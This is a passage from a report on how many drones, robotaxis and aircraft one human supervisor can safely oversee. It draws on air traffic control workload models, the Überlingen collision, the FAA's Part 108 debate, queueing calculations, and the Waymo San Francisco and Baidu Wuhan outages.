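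To split a sector, its controller briefs a colleague on the traffic in one part, then hands over those aircraft and their radio frequency. Sectors can also be split by height. One controller told the ICAO workshop that her centre had done this at 29,000 feet so that colleagues in the lower sector could work on climbing and crossing traffic without interruptions from aircraft passing overhead.

Splitting a sector divides the existing work but also adds more. If the sector in the table is split in half across the flow of traffic, each half has eight aircraft, but every aircraft crosses an extra boundary and spends only ten minutes in each half. On the same assumptions, each controller is busy 56 percent of the time, and together they do about 40 percent more work than one controller did before. A company that halves each coordinator's area should therefore not expect to halve each coordinator's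 workload.

Adding a planning controller has limits too, because only one person can usefully talk to the aircraft on a frequency. The planner takes over coordination, but the executive controller still handles the 16-second instructions.

All of this depends on having staff available. Payne said the FAA schedules enough controllers on each shift to open every sector needed for normal peak traffic, plus a reserve to cover breaks, training and other duties. Under that policy, the number of aircraft per controller varies through the day because managers combine sectors at night and separate them in the morning. The mine controllers Chirgwin observed had no such reserve of staff.

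The FAA uses a task-based model to help judge how many controllers a sector needs. The National Academies reviewed the model in 2010 and noted that task times do not capture stress, fatigue or expertise.

#### Delay on the ground

When no more capacity is available, European managers give flights later departure times, called slots. The local control centre makes the final decision on whether to restrict traffic in its own airspace and works out the details with EUROCONTROL's network staff. A delayed aircraft waits at the gate, where it burns little or no fuel and adds no work for the overloaded controller.

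Holding back take-offs may be the most useful practice for drone companies to copy. A drone on its charger is in a safe state, and its owner can keep it there without asking an airline or another country. However, the FAA's managers work from forecasts an hour or more ahead, while a customer may order a delivery minutes before take-off, so a drone company would have to react faster or keep more coordinator time in reserve. As with Zoox's robotaxis, holding back new trips also doesn't help with those already under way.

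### Airline dispatchers

Airline dispatchers, like controllers, look after several flights from the ground. They plan each flight's route and fuel, watch the weather and follow the flight until it lands. Under the US rules for scheduled airlines, the captain and the dispatcher share responsibility for planning the flight and deciding whether it may leave. During the flight, the captain is in command, but the dispatcher must monitor its progress and pass on any information that affects its safety.

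Section 121.395 of the federal aviation regulations requires an airline to provide "enough" qualified dispatchers at each centre to keep proper control of every flight. It sets no ratio of flights to dispatchers, so the airline must justify how much work it gives them. Another section limits their hours, and an airline may not normally schedule a dispatcher for more than ten hours in a row.

A requirement for "enough" dispatchers suits a job whose workload varies. Twenty short flights in clear weather may need less attention than five that are heading for a line of thunderstorms. But it is hard to enforce in advance. An inspector can easily see that an airline has exceeded a fixed number, whereas a shortage of dispatchers may only become obvious after something has gone wrong.

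Waymo rejects comparisons between its robotaxi assistants and flight dispatchers, because a dispatcher is responsible for monitoring a flight, its weather and its mechanical condition for the whole journey. Aurora, the driverless-truck company, drew a comparison with dispatchers in its own reply to Senator Markey, in which Interiano wrote that its specialists advise a truck as traditional dispatchers advise human drivers. The two companies may not disagree, since a haulage firm's dispatcher has a different job from an airline's.

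Waymo is right about its own staff, but its answer also makes its figure of 43 cars per agent a weaker precedent for aviation. A flight coordinator who must watch the weather and nearby traffic is closer to an airline dispatcher than to a Waymo agent. Even the dispatcher is an imperfect match, because if a dispatcher misses a storm, the crew can see it through the windscreen or on their own radar.

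### One controller for several airports

In a remote tower, cameras replace the view from the tower windows, and the controller watches screens that may be hundreds of kilometres from the airport. Örnsköldsvik, a small airport in northern Sweden, switched to a remote tower in 2015. A remote controller may still handle only one airport at a time, so the supervision ratio does not necessarily rise. In that case, the savings come from shared premises and from staff who can move between airports.

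The closer precedent for drones is one controller serving two or more airports at once. The Irish Aviation Authority tried this with live traffic in 2016, when controllers in Dublin handled Cork and Shannon, both separately and together. The authority concluded that one controller could safely serve both airports when traffic was light. A limited trial in quiet periods is reasonable evidence that the equipment and procedures work, but weak evidence about rare events, such as an emergency at one airport while an aircraft is landing at the other.

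How often two airports need attention at the same time depends heavily on traffic. Suppose two hypothetical airports each have four take-offs or landings an hour, and each movement needs five minutes of close attention. If the flights come at random, both airports will need attention at once about 8 percent of the time, or five minutes an hour. Doubling the traffic to eight movements an hour at each airport roughly triples the overlap, to about 24 percent. A limit on the number of airports per controller would therefore do little to control workload without a limit on movements.

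Controllers can avoid some of the overlap. They can ask a departing aircraft to wait at the runway while another lands elsewhere, and an airport can coordinate its timetable with its neighbour's. Private pilots who fly by sight are harder to schedule. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, warns that an uncontrolled flow of such flights adds to a tower controller's workload and can undermine efforts to manage fatigue. It adds that a controller's mental work depends on the number and complexity of problems as well as the number of aircraft.

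One advantage of remote towers over drone supervision is that a controller can hand a second airport to a colleague at the next desk. This works only if the colleague is there, qualified for that airport and not already busy.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled the airspace from Zurich. Two controllers were on the night shift, but one was resting, a practice the company had tolerated for years when traffic was light.

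The other controller was working two positions with separate screens and radio frequencies. Technicians were servicing the main radar system, which left him without the usual visual warning of a conflict. The main telephone lines were also out of service and the backup had a fault. When a delayed airliner needed to land at Friedrichshafen, he tried repeatedly to phone the airport and could not get through. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two jets converging and tried to call him with a warning, but could not get through either.

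The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. The onboard collision-avoidance systems instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended towards each other.

The number of aircraft would not have looked alarming, which is why the second controller was resting. But each aircraft took more work because the equipment that normally reduced it was unavailable. Thirty-six seconds per aircraft is not a reliable estimate when the controller has to keep redialling a dead telephone line. Payne told the ICAO workshop that managers should cut a sector's capacity for as long as such a fault lasts. In Zurich, that would have meant calling back the resting controller or restricting traffic before the maintenance began.

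Drone companies will also be tempted to have one coordinator cover two desks on quiet nights, when few drones are flying. A software update or a failed network can then remove the margin within seconds. A rule could require companies to switch to a lower, precalculated limit on the number of drones whenever a warning system or communication link is out of service.

### A pilot in every aircraft

The main objection to this precedent is still that controllers, dispatchers and remote towers all deal with aircraft that have pilots. The 36 seconds covers only the controller's share of the work, and pilots are still flying the aircraft when the controller is overloaded. At Überlingen, the crews had instructions that would have prevented the collision if both had followed them.

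Supporters can reply that the objection invalidates the numbers but not the method. Timing tasks, setting a threshold and holding back traffic don't require a pilot on board. A drone company would have to add to the list every task that a crew normally does and the company's software does not.

Suppose a drone flight lasts 20 minutes and takes 24 seconds of a coordinator's time, including a share of the monitoring. With a threshold of 70 percent, the coordinator has 840 seconds available in those 20 minutes, enough for 35 drones. If one flight in 200 loses its link and each lost link takes ten minutes to handle, this adds an average of only three seconds per flight, but it lowers the limit from 35 drones to 31.

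During those ten minutes, the coordinator is fully occupied with one drone while about 30 others continue to fly, and nobody does the six or seven minutes of work that those drones need. Airliners in the same position would still have their crews. A drone company would need a second coordinator who can take over at once, or drones that can safely go without attention for that long. A threshold based on average workload is therefore safe only if the company also plans for the worst single task.

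Planners would also need a source for the task times. The FAA's current model draws on a full year of traffic data, but routine flights with one coordinator for many drones have barely begun. Simulation could supply the first estimates, as it does in Europe, though the FAA's *Models to determine Airspace Capacity* says planners must check any model against live observation or real-time exercises. Payne recommended starting with a cautious capacity in airspace where airlines have just gained the freedom to choose their own routes, which authorities could raise as controllers gained experience. The same approach would suit drones.

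## The case that flight is too different

Air traffic controllers' limits assume a pilot in every aircraft. In the other precedents, the robotaxis, haul trucks and trains can stop, and mines and railways also control most of what moves around their vehicles. A delivery drone in trouble over a suburb keeps using energy, may be near a helicopter that does not broadcast its position, and has people underneath it. On this view, a drone company cannot use ratios such as 43 robotaxis per agent or 25 trucks per mine controller, because they depend on the vehicles being able to stop.

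Pilots' associations supply most of the facts behind this case, although ratios are not their main subject. The FAA said that more than half of the first round of comments on the proposed Part 108 concerned right of way, and it reopened the comment period until February 2026 to ask for more on the issue (AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*).

### What the pilots' associations object to

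The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents nearly 80,000 pilots according to its president, Ambrosi (2026), has held much the same position for over a decade. Speaking for the union, Moak (2014) told Congress that flying must stay equally safe wherever the pilot sits and however much of the work is automated. He called a well-qualified pilot the most important safety component of any commercial aircraft. ALPA (2025) later argued that no automation can match a crew's judgment in complex situations where time is short.

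That later statement was about airliners flying with one pilot during the cruise, so it applies less clearly to a small delivery drone. A pilots' union also has an interest in keeping pilots employed. Still, something has to handle an urgent problem in the air, and a supervisor with thirty aircraft can give each one less time than a crew can.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) objects that Part 108 would give drones the right of way over some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Drones would have this priority mainly away from airports, the busiest controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas, and the crewed aircraft's pilot would have to avoid them. AOPA (2025) cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled how likely a pilot flying at 60 to 160 knots was to spot a small drone. The chance was far below 50 percent in every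 case, and well under 10 percent for drones like those hobbyists fly.

A drone may also fail to detect a crewed aircraft. At least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States have no electrical system and cannot carry the standard position transmitter. Portable transmitters could help, but the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association expects some pilots to go without them and some devices to fail. It also disputes the assumption that few people fly below 500 feet, where crop sprayers, seaplanes, police helicopters and power-line inspectors work.

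This is a strong objection to the proposed right of way but a weaker one to high supervision ratios, because a person supervising a single drone would not see an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position on the traffic display either. AOPA would require every drone to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft in all airspace, whether or not they broadcast, while the proposal requires this only in some airspace. If drones could do this reliably, the supervisor would lose one of the main reasons to watch the traffic display, and a higher ratio would be easier to defend.

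#### Five hours of experience

The training objections bear more directly on ratios. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, objects in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight” Commercial Drones* (2025) that the proposed five hours of supervised flying are too few. Other commercial operations require at least 25 hours on revenue flights. The Pilot Institute points out that airline dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training, while Part 108 has no comparable standard test for flight coordinators, according to DroneXL (2025). The Pilot Institute sells pilot training, but the comparison is fair because both jobs involve following several flights from the ground.

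FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA chose not to require a pilot's certificate because the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention to keep flights safe. If the FAA is right, the coordinator's training and the supervision ratio matter less. But the rule could leave someone with little training in charge of many aircraft if the coordinator turns out to be the last safeguard.

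Drone industry groups and numerous operators also objected that no pilot could take the controls, according to DLA Piper. But the drone industry and pilot groups have disagreed for years about the broader direction of the rules. In 2022, 64 of the 86 members of an FAA advisory committee voted for its recommendations on flights beyond the operator's sight, some with reservations, and ten voted against, including ALPA, according to JD Supra. AOPA, which also voted against, complains that the committee's industry leaders all came from the drone business.

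### How supporters of high ratios reply

Supporters reply that the aircraft's automation does most of the piloting, so the supervisor does not need to give each flight as much attention as a pilot would. A working group convened by NASA took this approach in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025). Its definition of multi-aircraft operations requires automation with the authority to make many of the decisions about flight safety. The group adds that a higher ratio needs more automation, and that very high ratios might cost more to reach than people expect. Staff from Wisk and Joby, two companies developing air taxis, reviewed the paper. It presents ideas for further research and is not NASA's official position.

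Wing has the highest ratio with published test results, a maximum of 200 drones in flight per pilot in its 2024 simulator study. That figure comes from a test, so it does not show what the FAA allows Wing to do with real drones. Lacher cites Wing's Dallas flights as an example of multi-aircraft operations already taking place under waivers or exemptions. These operations involve small drones in places where they are less likely to meet other aircraft.

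Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, plans air taxis without a pilot on board, and Reliable Robotics plans uncrewed cargo planes that use ordinary runways. Lacher names both as examples of larger aircraft that will have to fly among other traffic, but gives no supervision ratio for either. Neither plan fits within Part 108, which excludes passengers, keeps drones below 400 feet and prohibits flights near airports. Approving a high ratio for delivery drones would therefore do little to establish what ratio these two companies could use.

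Furchtgott-Roth, of the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, replies to the critics that Part 108 would formalise flights that companies already make, with strong safety margins, under waivers. Those flights are good evidence that small drones can work in selected places, but weaker evidence that they would work for thousands of new operators, because the FAA examined each existing operation before granting the waiver.

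The FAA plans to address the traffic problem by making aircraft electronically aware of each other. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) calls for aviation to stop relying on pilots "looking out of plexiglass windows" to avoid collisions, but it puts that shift at the end of the decade or later. A drone company that wants a high supervision ratio before then needs another way to deal with aircraft that do not broadcast. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to AVweb.

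### How long each vehicle can wait

The dispute is mainly about whether a vehicle can make itself safe while it waits for a person. The table applies only if the vehicle still works well enough to stop or fly under control.

| Vehicle | How it waits | What limits the wait | What the wait costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Stops on the shoulder | Passengers' patience, nearby traffic | A late trip, sometimes a blocked lane |
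| Haul truck | Stops on the mine road | Need to reopen the road | Lost production, risk to the recovery crew |
| Metro train | Stops between stations | Passengers' health and patience | Delays along the line, trapped passengers |
| Small multirotor drone | Hovers | Battery, often within minutes | Energy it needs to get home |
| Fixed-wing cargo plane | Circles | Fuel or battery | Airspace, and attention from other pilots |
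| Passenger air taxi | Circles, or hovers briefly | Battery and passengers' health | Energy, with people on board |

Stopping on land is not always safe. A robotaxi stopped in a narrow street can block an ambulance. Passengers in a stalled train may force the doors, and a train stopped in a smoky tunnel is in more danger than one that reaches the next station. A vehicle must also detect when it is safe to move to a stopping place, which the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian failed to do.

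Even so, ground vehicles have a large advantage because the harm from waiting usually grows gradually. If a remote assistant answers a stopped robotaxi after ten minutes instead of one, the delay is a nuisance. An aircraft can wait only as long as its energy lasts. A drone with eight minutes of energy left can hover for most of that time at little risk, but it must land before the eight minutes are up.

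AOPA argues in its comments that drones should give way to crewed aircraft because many drones can stop, hover and change course more abruptly than almost any other aircraft. This helps the drone companies here, since a hovering drone is the nearest thing in the air to a parked car, though only for a few minutes and only if nothing is about to fly into it.

### What an aircraft can do alone

An aircraft that loses contact with its supervisor or develops a fault can hold, return, divert, land at a prepared site or release a parachute if it has one. Holding gains time, while the other options end the flight or bring it closer to an end.

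Returning to base lets the drone land at a site the company knows, but the trip may take longer than planned. A drone that flies at 40 miles per hour covers eight miles in 12 minutes in calm air. Against a 20-mile-per-hour headwind, the same trip takes 24 minutes, which is too long if the drone has 20 minutes of energy left.

Diverting can solve this if there is a closer landing site. The site must be open and clear of people and other aircraft, which a person can check with a camera. Without a person, the site or the aircraft needs sensors to check this, and the plan must still work when the aircraft has lost its connection. A prepared site with these checks is the closest equivalent to a road's hard shoulder, and the company has to build enough of them that one is always within range.

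A drone's last resort is a parachute, which reduces the speed of impact, but the wind largely determines where the drone lands. A drone that releases its parachute at 400 feet and sinks at 5 metres per second takes about 24 seconds to come down. A wind of 10 metres per second would carry it about 240 metres in that time, possibly onto a road. A parachute also needs some height to open, so it may not help when a fault occurs just before landing.

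Lacher's group suggests that an aircraft that loses its link may sometimes be safest continuing to its planned destination, because controllers and other pilots can then predict where it is going. Its collision-avoidance system would probably still work, but only with information from its own sensors and receivers. The supervisor might be able to phone air traffic control and explain what the aircraft should do next.

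#### Multirotors, cargo planes and air taxis

A small multirotor can stop in mid-air and land vertically in a space not much larger than itself, so a company can prepare many landing sites cheaply. But hovering drains its small battery quickly, so it can't stay in the air for long. High ratios of aircraft to supervisors are therefore more plausible for multirotors that can land on their own before the battery runs out than for those that need a person to choose where they land.

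A fixed-wing cargo plane has to keep moving forward, because its wings provide lift only when air flows over them. It can usually circle for much longer than a multirotor can hover, and it can glide for some distance if the engine fails, so its supervisor can have more time to think. But it has fewer places to land, because it needs a runway or a long clear field. A large plane also needs more attention from controllers, who have to keep other traffic away from it while it circles.

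An air taxi that flies on wings and lands on rotors has some of the advantages of both, but a full-size aircraft uses a great deal of power to hover. It differs from a delivery drone mainly in carrying passengers. A delivery company can choose to lose a drone over an empty field, while an air taxi company has to land its passengers unharmed. Passengers could report smoke or illness, as they do on metros, but each report would take some of the supervisor's time. Air taxis are therefore the worst place to start with a high ratio of aircraft to supervisors, even if their automation is better than a small drone's.

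### Twenty minutes and six aircraft

Because flight time is limited, an otherwise tolerable wait for a supervisor can lead to the loss of an aircraft. Suppose six aircraft need help at the same moment, each with 20 minutes of usable reserve before it must begin its final landing. None can resolve its problem alone, and each needs four minutes of a supervisor's undivided attention. One supervisor would need 24 minutes to help all six, so the last aircraft would run out of reserve before getting help.

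The supervisor finishes the first case after four minutes, the second after eight, and the fifth after exactly 20. The sixth would need until minute 24, so it runs out of reserve just as the supervisor turns to it. One supervisor can clear five cases at most:

cases cleared in time = usable reserve ÷ attention per case, rounded down = 20 ÷ 4 = 5

The fifth case leaves no time to spare. If each aircraft needs another three minutes to fly to a landing site after the supervisor has dealt with it, the supervisor has 17 minutes, enough for four cases. Ignoring that flying time, a six-minute reserve would be enough for only one case, and an hour's reserve would be enough for fifteen. Carrying an hour of reserve fuel may therefore let a supervisor handle more cases than extra training would, unless the training makes each case much quicker to handle.

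The order in which the supervisor handles aircraft also matters if their reserves differ. An aircraft with only six minutes left has to go first. If it goes second, the supervisor finishes its case at minute eight, which is too late, even though a different order would have left enough time for every aircraft. So the supervisor's screen should rank requests by time remaining, whereas a robotaxi company can often answer them in the order they arrive.

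If six robotaxis parked safely on the shoulder requested help at once, and each request took the same time to handle as before, the last car would wait 20 minutes. Its passengers might complain or get out. In the air, the sixth aircraft needs either a second supervisor or the ability to finish the flight without help.

How often this happens depends on why the aircraft need help. With 30 drones in the air, 20-minute flights and one lost link in every 200 flights, six or more independent failures would begin within the same 20 minutes only about once in 70 million such periods. That figure does not apply when failures share a cause, such as a network outage.

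Companies can also avoid this limit when all six aircraft have the same problem, because one command could send them all to prepared sites, much as Wing's pause applies to the whole operation. Better still, each aircraft could land by itself when its reserve reached a set level, whether or not a supervisor had responded. If the supervisor was late, the company would then lose a delivery instead of an aircraft. A high ratio may therefore be acceptable, even though aircraft cannot wait indefinitely, if each one can reliably end its flight alone.

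### Too fast for the supervisor

Some problems cannot wait in a queue. A drone at Part 108's maximum speed of 87 knots and a light aircraft at 100 knots, meeting head-on, approach each other at 187 knots and close a one-mile gap in less than 20 seconds. The Transportation Trades Department wants a minimum separation of one mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically around commercial airports, if the FAA ever allows drones there. A supervisor who noticed the conflict as soon as the aircraft came within that distance would still have to understand it, send a command and leave the drone enough time to turn.

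Some of Wing's pilots took minutes to respond to a weather report that called for a pause. It would be unreasonable to rely on someone that slow to prevent a head-on collision, even if they supervised only one drone. The drone itself has to avoid the other aircraft, and the supervisor can at best keep the two apart earlier, by delaying a launch or changing a route.

The companies' traffic software can help only with traffic it has data on. Part 108 would let several certified private services, called automated data service providers, coordinate drones' flight plans in the same airspace. The Transportation Trades Department worries that the proposal does not explain how these providers would share information with each other and with controllers. If they share it poorly, a coordinator's screen may not show another company's drone approaching.

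Weather, unlike other traffic, can limit where an aircraft is able to land as well as endanger it. A headwind can put the home base out of reach, and fog or gusts may close the nearest landing site. When rain arrives, a mine can stop its trucks where they are, but a drone company has to bring its drones down through the weather or send them somewhere else, so it has to decide earlier.

### Talking to controllers

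Radio communication with controllers limits how many larger uncrewed aircraft one pilot can supervise, a problem that small delivery drones mostly avoid. Lacher explains that most larger uncrewed aircraft now fly under instrument flight rules, so a controller keeps them apart from other traffic and the remote pilot has to answer by radio. A pilot supervising several aircraft in different sectors might need to listen to several controllers at once. Two controllers could speak at the same time, or the pilot could give one aircraft's instruction to another. If the pilot answers slowly, the controller may also have to leave larger gaps between aircraft, which affects other traffic.

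The working group considered assigning each remote pilot to one sector. The pilot would supervise all the company's aircraft there and speak to one controller on one frequency, then hand each aircraft to a colleague when it crossed the boundary. This might solve much of the radio problem, but staffing would depend on where the aircraft were. A company with 24 aircraft spread over 12 sectors would need 12 pilots, an average of two aircraft each, however good its automation. The plan could also fail at short notice if controllers split a sector or sent an aircraft into one where the company had no pilot. Controllers might also confuse aircraft that all answer in the same voice.

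The group favours research into removing most of these conversations. Sensors and software would do what a pilot flying under visual rules does by looking outside. Controllers could also preapprove little-used airspace around airports for uncrewed aircraft to fly in without routine radio contact. The group assumes that the technology would become available and acceptable to regulators in the decade after the Part 108 rule, so its proposal is more a plan for the 2030s than a defence of high ratios today.

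For flights that use busy airports, the group suggests returning to one pilot per aircraft during departure and arrival, and perhaps in emergencies. This would sharply reduce the average number of aircraft per pilot. If an hour-long flight has its own pilot for the first and last ten minutes and shares one with nine other aircraft for the remaining 40, it needs 24 minutes of pilot time, which works out to an average of 2.5 aircraft per pilot.

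pilot time per flight = 20 + 40 ÷ 10 = 24 minutes

With flights spread evenly through the day, a pilot who works the full hour can cover 60 ÷ 24 = 2.5 flights. The company could truthfully advertise a ratio of ten to one during cruise while employing pilots at two and a half to one. Even if one pilot could supervise an unlimited number of cruising aircraft, the average could not exceed three to one. The average would be lower on short flights, because departure and arrival take up a larger share of the time.

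### People below and nobody at the roadside

Other traffic can hit a stopped car, but a failed drone can fall on people below. The proposed Part 108 would divide the ground into five categories of population density, restrict flights more heavily where more people live or gather, and prohibit them over large open-air events. The Transportation Trades Department wants drones over people limited to 55 pounds until there is more safety data, while the proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds. At the same speed, a 1,320-pound drone hits with 24 times the energy of a 55-pound one, and a parachute big enough to slow it would add weight. A supervision ratio that is reasonable for small drones over farmland may therefore be reckless for heavy ones over a town, even if both need the same amount of attention.

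Two crashes in Arizona show that a single hazard can bring down more than one aircraft. Press reports of 1 October 2025, cited by AOPA, said that two Amazon delivery drones had hit the same crane boom in Tolleson within minutes. Each drone weighed more than 50 pounds, and debris fell into two car parks, though nobody was hurt. AOPA did not speculate about the cause but thought that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to a systemic problem. A supervisor might have prevented the second crash by pausing flights after the first, but someone would have had to recognise within minutes that the first drone had hit an obstacle and not, say, had a radio failure.

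Aircraft are also harder to reach when something goes wrong. A mine can send a worker to drive a stopped truck away, and a metro can send staff to a stalled train. Nobody can board a drone in flight, so its field crew can do little until it lands. A small team may be able to serve many aircraft from a prepared landing site, but if a drone lands in a garden or on a roof, someone has to find it, keep people away from the battery and rotors, and explain to the property owner what happened. An air taxi company could keep staff at its landing sites to help passengers out, but a passenger who falls ill ten minutes from the nearest site will have to wait that long for help.

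## What happens when many vehicles need help at once

A supervision ratio is an average, so it is most reliable when vehicles need help at different times. Two drones hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. Robotaxi companies have since had much larger failures, each with a single cause, in San Francisco in December 2025 and Wuhan in March 2026.

### Independent requests

The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a request will have to wait. Its only inputs are the number of agents, n, and the offered load, a (the average number of requests in progress).

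chance of waiting = X ÷ (X + S)

Here X = (aⁿ ÷ n!) × n ÷ (n − a), which represents the cases where every agent is busy. S is the sum of aᵏ ÷ k! for k from 0 to n − 1, which represents the cases where at least one agent is free.

Suppose a company has one agent per 20 vehicles and each vehicle needs help 4 percent of the time, the top of the range that Cruise disclosed in 2023. An agent working alone then has a load of 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, so X is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and S is 1. The chance that a vehicle has to wait is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent. The table gives the same calculation for larger pools, assuming that cases take two minutes on average.

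| Agents | Vehicles | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 41% | 1 minute |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2% | 6 seconds |

All three companies have the same ratio of vehicles to agents, and their agents are equally busy. The larger pools do better because chance bursts of requests from some vehicles coincide with lulls from others.

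The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that the time each one takes varies widely. It also assumes that any free agent can take any request, that no vehicle gives up waiting, and that the supply of vehicles is endless. In reality, a car that is already waiting makes no new requests, which lowers the lone agent's figure to about 70 percent and affects the larger pools less.

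A company can use the advantage of a large pool to save on staff. With 86 agents for 2,000 vehicles, the ratio would rise from 20 to 23 vehicles per agent, and about 40 percent of requests would wait, but only for 20 seconds on average. This is a sensible saving on an ordinary day, but an average of only six agents (7 percent) would be free, compared with 20 percent before.

### Requests with a shared cause

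Now suppose a quarter of the 200 vehicles request help within one minute, and each case takes an agent two minutes. The 50 cases require 100 minutes of work, so ten agents need ten minutes to clear them if they do nothing else.

Meanwhile, the other 150 vehicles still make about three requests a minute. Ten agents can finish five cases a minute, so at first the backlog shrinks by only two a minute. It then shrinks more slowly as the helped vehicles start making ordinary requests again. Clearing it takes about 35 minutes.

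| Vehicles | Agents | Vehicles in trouble at once | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 50 | 35 minutes |
| 2,000 | 100 | 500 | 35 minutes |
| 2,000 | 86 | 500 | 73 minutes |
| 2,000 | 100 | 50 | 5 minutes |

The larger pool has no advantage when the same share of its fleet needs help, and the company that saved 14 agents takes twice as long to recover. Pooling helps when the problem is local, as in the last row, because agents who normally serve other cities can work on the backlog. A worldwide pool therefore protects well against a power cut in one city but poorly against a faulty update to every car.

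### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they should proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

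According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except in limited areas still without power.

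Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Since each stop lasted at least two minutes, they totaled at least 53 hours. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car by hand, at least 63 times according to SFCTA.

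#### Why the agents fell behind

Waymo later told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. At the dark intersections, however, cars that had requested confirmation waited for an answer. A few hundred requests like these may halt a company's operations even if thousands of others need no answer, so an average across all requests can be misleading.

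Waymo introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and says it had not yet adapted them to its current scale. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that the cars' software did not seem to have failed.

A low ratio would not necessarily have prevented the backlog. If Waymo had about 70 agents on duty that evening, the number it reported two months later, there were at most 12 cars in the affected area for each agent. That is far below the fleet-wide ratio of 43 to 1, although the agents also had to serve other cities.

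More remote agents would have helped, because most of the stopped cars needed only an answer from one. But agents could not have helped a car without a connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention lost connections.

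#### The queue on the telephone

City officials also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

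Supervision ratios do not normally include hotline staff, but a shared failure increases their work too. Remote agents could have been responding to requests from cars within seconds while a fire crew was still on hold about a car blocking its way.

Waymo might have avoided much of this by suspending the service sooner. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its managers told a hearing in March that they had let trips in progress continue so that passengers could reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic. Letting trips continue was reasonable for each passenger, but it kept more cars on streets where they might need help.

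The traffic jams also raise doubts about what counts as a safe state. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams show why the engineering standard for automated driving needs a minimum requirement for that state. A car waiting in the middle of an intersection is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can block an ambulance.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless cars stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, which had more than 1,000 cars in the city (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*). The cars began to stall at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026).

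Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some cars stopped on elevated roads and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. They could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of cars rear-ended by other vehicles.

Passengers who asked for help had very different experiences. One was told that rescue would arrive in five minutes. When it had not come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an employee in just over ten seconds. The employee blamed a network fault, offered a refund and let the passenger get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and he phoned customer service more than 20 times before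 anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

The same Chinese news site attributes the stoppage to a fault in the company's cloud system, and the police suspected a system failure. Baidu had not published a cause by September. People in the industry suggested to Chinese media that something unexpected had triggered a safety check and that the cars had stopped as designed. If so, stopping the cars to prevent one kind of accident created a hazard in a hundred places at once.

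Without a confirmed cause, nobody outside the company can say whether more remote assistants would have got the cars moving. If the cars had lost contact with the central system, assistants could probably have done little. More phone staff would have helped passengers, and more road crews could have moved the cars. If each crew needed 15 minutes to reach and move a car, ten crews would need two and a half hours to clear 100 cars.

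The service took much longer to recover than the roads did. Baidu suspended it throughout the city and reopened it only in early August, in a few outlying districts. Even then, users in one district waited a long time without getting a car, FintecDaily reports. The failure also held up competitors whose cars had kept running. Regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences across China, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. They had resumed by July, after an industry-wide review, according to its *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

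### Network failures in mines and on metros

When haul trucks or driverless trains lose their connection and stop, the people who restart them have a lot to do at once.

In the Western Australian near miss of December 2019, a failed wireless trailer stopped only two trucks. Another controller might have noticed that staff were mistaken about why the trucks had stopped, but could not have repaired the trailer or driven the trucks away.

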